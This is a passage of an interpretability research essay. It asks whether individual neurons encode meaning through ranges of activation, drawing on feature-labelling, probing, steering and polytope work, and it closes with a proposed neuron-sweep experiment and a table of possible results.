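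*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the tokens that activate the bridge feature have nothing to do with the bridge. A reply argues that strong activations deserve more weight because removing them harms a model's predictions more than removing weak ones. It proposes measuring a concept's share of a feature's total activation instead of its share of the tokens. For the recipe neuron, this would raise tax law's share from 50% to 73%, making the label look better even though later layers use both topics.

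The reply's argument depends on how the rest of the network works. Bricken and colleagues note that in their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is nearly proportional to its activation. They think stronger activations probably have larger effects in larger models too, but say there is no conclusive argument for this. A range code would be an exception, because the signal for recipes is strongest at 0.3. The one-layer model couldn't have shown such an exception, since it has no later neurons to detect a middle range.

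Cleaning up features can also remove the evidence that a neuron means something different at low activations. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. With a cut-off of 0.4, the recipe neuron would respond only to tax law. The rounding would delete every recipe signal but only 12% of the total squared activation.

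### Probes and steering

A linear probe on the recipe neuron could give almost any result, depending on the texts used for comparison. In the natural mix of texts, the activation separates recipes from everything else with an AUROC of 99%. But a cut-off of 0.15 would also flag all the tax law, so half of the flagged texts would not be recipes. With equal shares of ordinary text, recipes and tax law, the AUROC would be 50%, no better than guessing. A probe with two cut-offs would classify every text correctly, but this would show only that the neuron meets the encoding condition. Probes usually read a whole layer, so they may detect recipes from other neurons and give this one almost no weight.

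A network may have a linear code even when linear probes fail. Elhage and colleagues include a comment by Neel Nanda about a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that a small nonlinear probe could read whether each square was black, white or empty, but a linear one could not. They could also change the model's moves by editing its state until the nonlinear probe indicated a different board, which seemed to be strong evidence for a nonlinear code. Nanda found that the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that linear probes read this well. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to read colour, which is the exclusive-or of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, since the players alternate.

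Steering could reveal a range code, but researchers usually steer too hard. Adding 0.3w to the stream on a neutral text would produce recipes, and adding 0.8w would produce tax law. Bricken and colleagues fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum. They also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, which made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They regard the results as compelling evidence that their descriptions match how the model uses the features. That is reasonable for strong activations, but these experiments don't test intermediate ones. At ten times its maximum, the recipe neuron would have an activation of 8, and the simple detector a − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.3) would give −7.4, so the model would become much less likely to write recipes.

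### Scaling a whole layer

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when activations change in size but not in direction. They multiplied all the activations in one layer of the image model InceptionV1 by the same factor, then ran the later layers on the result. As the factor grew, the predicted class often changed. For example, the model relabeled a photo of a cougar as a cheetah.

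The space of possible activations can be divided into regions called polytopes. In a ReLU network, each later neuron is either on or off, and each combination of on and off neurons corresponds to one polytope. Within a polytope, the rest of the network computes weighted sums plus constants, so a direction has a consistent effect. When scaling carries the activations across a boundary, a neuron switches on or off and the effect can change. The recipe detector has such a boundary at 0.3, where its slope goes from 1 to −1.

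Black and colleagues expected the network's classification to change where boundaries are densest, but found only partial support. As they scaled a layer's activations from zero up to their original values, boundary density peaked about halfway. The peak also appeared when they replaced the image's activations with random noise, but not in untrained networks. Beyond the original values, the boundaries thinned out, but the classification still changed many times. Black and colleagues conclude that the boundaries mark only the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

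The class changes aren't good evidence of range codes, because fixed constants in later layers can explain them. For any positive factor k, ReLU(kz) = k · ReLU(z). If the later layers had no constants, scaling a layer's activations by k would multiply every class score by k and leave the order of the classes unchanged. With constants, scaling has the same effect on the order as dividing every later constant by k. It therefore makes all later cut-offs weaker or stronger together, which can alter predictions even in a network whose neurons all have graded codes. Black and colleagues also agree with critics that strongly scaled activations lie outside the values the network normally encounters.

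Their other experiments don't isolate magnitude either. They grouped similar activations from a layer and found that most groups had one meaning, but the groups could differ in direction as well as magnitude. They also found that boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, which suggests that networks place boundaries where they are useful. In GPT-2 small, the directions they extracted mostly had a single meaning, which counts against a strong version of their view. But they compared activations with these directions using cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, so they couldn't tell whether weak and strong activations differed in meaning.

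### Could researchers decode a range code?

Elhage and colleagues think that nonlinear compression would not be a fundamental obstacle. Researchers could still identify the directions involved and work out the compression as they would any other circuit, perhaps with automated tools if it were common. For the recipe neuron, they would need to find w and the later neuron that computes ReLU(a − 0.3).

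They make an exception for a network that performs complex computation without unpacking the code, which they consider unlikely. Suppose a network packs two digits into one number, so that 0.12 stands for 1 and 2, and 0.35 for 3 and 5. Adding the packed numbers gives 0.47, which stands for 4 and 7. The network has done two additions at once without giving either digit a direction of its own. (This fails when a sum needs a carry, as in 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.53.) A long chain of such steps would be harder to interpret because researchers would have no convenient point at which to inspect the separate quantities.

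Black and colleagues argue that directions alone are the wrong unit of description, because later nonlinear functions can treat the same direction differently at different scales. They cite earlier work on BERT, which found that many directions thought to have one meaning everywhere may keep it only locally. They argue that even a complete dictionary of directions would not be enough, because each combination of active features interferes differently with the cut-offs that follow.

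However, the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues have not found a way to break them down into features that people can understand separately. They are unsure whether the benefits of their approach outweigh its drawbacks, and they say it would add little if networks mostly use linear representations.

Both positions accept that directions are often meaningful and that later layers are nonlinear. They differ on how often a direction changes meaning as its activation varies within the normal range, which neither paper measures. If this is rare, researchers can treat each case as an unusual circuit, as Elhage and colleagues propose. But they would first have to notice it, and top examples, autoencoders and strong steering would all make the recipe neuron look like an ordinary tax-law neuron.

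### Sweeping one neuron

A more direct test would vary one neuron's activation across its natural range while keeping the text fixed. Range masking only deletes activations, whereas this sweep would show what happens as the activation enters a range and leaves it at the other end.

The researcher would first record the neuron's activations on a large and varied collection of texts, then choose some neutral texts on which the neuron is nearly inactive. For each text, the researcher would set the activation to about 40 values between the lowest and highest observed, leave the other neurons in that layer unchanged, and let the later layers run. The measured effects, E(a), should include the activations of later neurons and the total probability of groups of related words, such as cooking terms. To find effects that rise and fall, the researcher could calculate:

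hump = E(peak) − the larger of E(lowest a) and E(highest a)

An effect that only rises or only falls has a hump of 0. The simple recipe detector's effect is 0 at an activation of 0, rises to a peak of 0.3, and falls to −0.2 at an activation of 0.8, so its hump is 0.3.

A word's probability would sometimes peak as the neuron's activation varied, even if the neuron didn't use ranges. Any large change to the model's state can damage its predictions, so the probability of the word it would have chosen anyway is likely to peak at the neuron's original activation. A peak that is evidence of ranges should instead occur at the activation that recipes normally produce.

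Repeating the sweep with random directions would show how often humps arise by chance. The researcher would add (a − a₀)r to the stream, where a₀ is the original activation and r is a random vector with the same length as the neuron's output vector. Networks tend to respond less to random directions than to meaningful ones, so it would be fairer to divide each hump by the difference between the effect's highest and lowest values. For the recipe detector, this gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The search must cover the same number of effects for real and random directions, because the largest of many thousands of humps will look impressive even if they are all accidental.

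The last step is to find the neurons that read the range. A later neuron that starts to respond only partway through the sweep, as ReLU(a − 0.3) does, would be one candidate. The gradient-based tracing method of Arora and colleagues could suggest others, but the researcher would have to run it at both 0.3 and 0.8, because the result depends on the network's current state. The researcher would then hold the candidates at their original activations and repeat the sweep.

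| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| All effects only rise or only fall | No sign of a range code on these texts; a graded or threshold code is enough |
| Humps are no larger than for random directions | The later layers are nonlinear, but this neuron has no special code |
| Single words peak, but related words as a group keep rising | A graded code, with stronger words replacing weaker ones |
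| The hump remains when all later neurons are held fixed | Competition in a softmax creates the range, either at the output or in attention |
| The hump is at the usual recipe level and disappears when a few later neurons are held fixed | A range code, with its readout identified |
| The hump is at a level that natural texts almost never produce | The network could respond to a range there, but does not normally use it |

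The release-date neuron in Llama-2-7b would be a good one to test first. Holding the later neurons fixed would show whether competition between the outputs is enough to explain the neuron's effect on the predicted decade.

A negative result for one neuron would be weak evidence about the rest of the model, and redundancy between neurons could hide a real range code. A large random sample would be more informative. If 3,000 randomly chosen neurons all tested negative, the researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the model's neurons have a range code that the test can detect. Testing each neuron at 40 activation values on each of 20 texts would take 2.4 million partial runs of the model, plus the controls.
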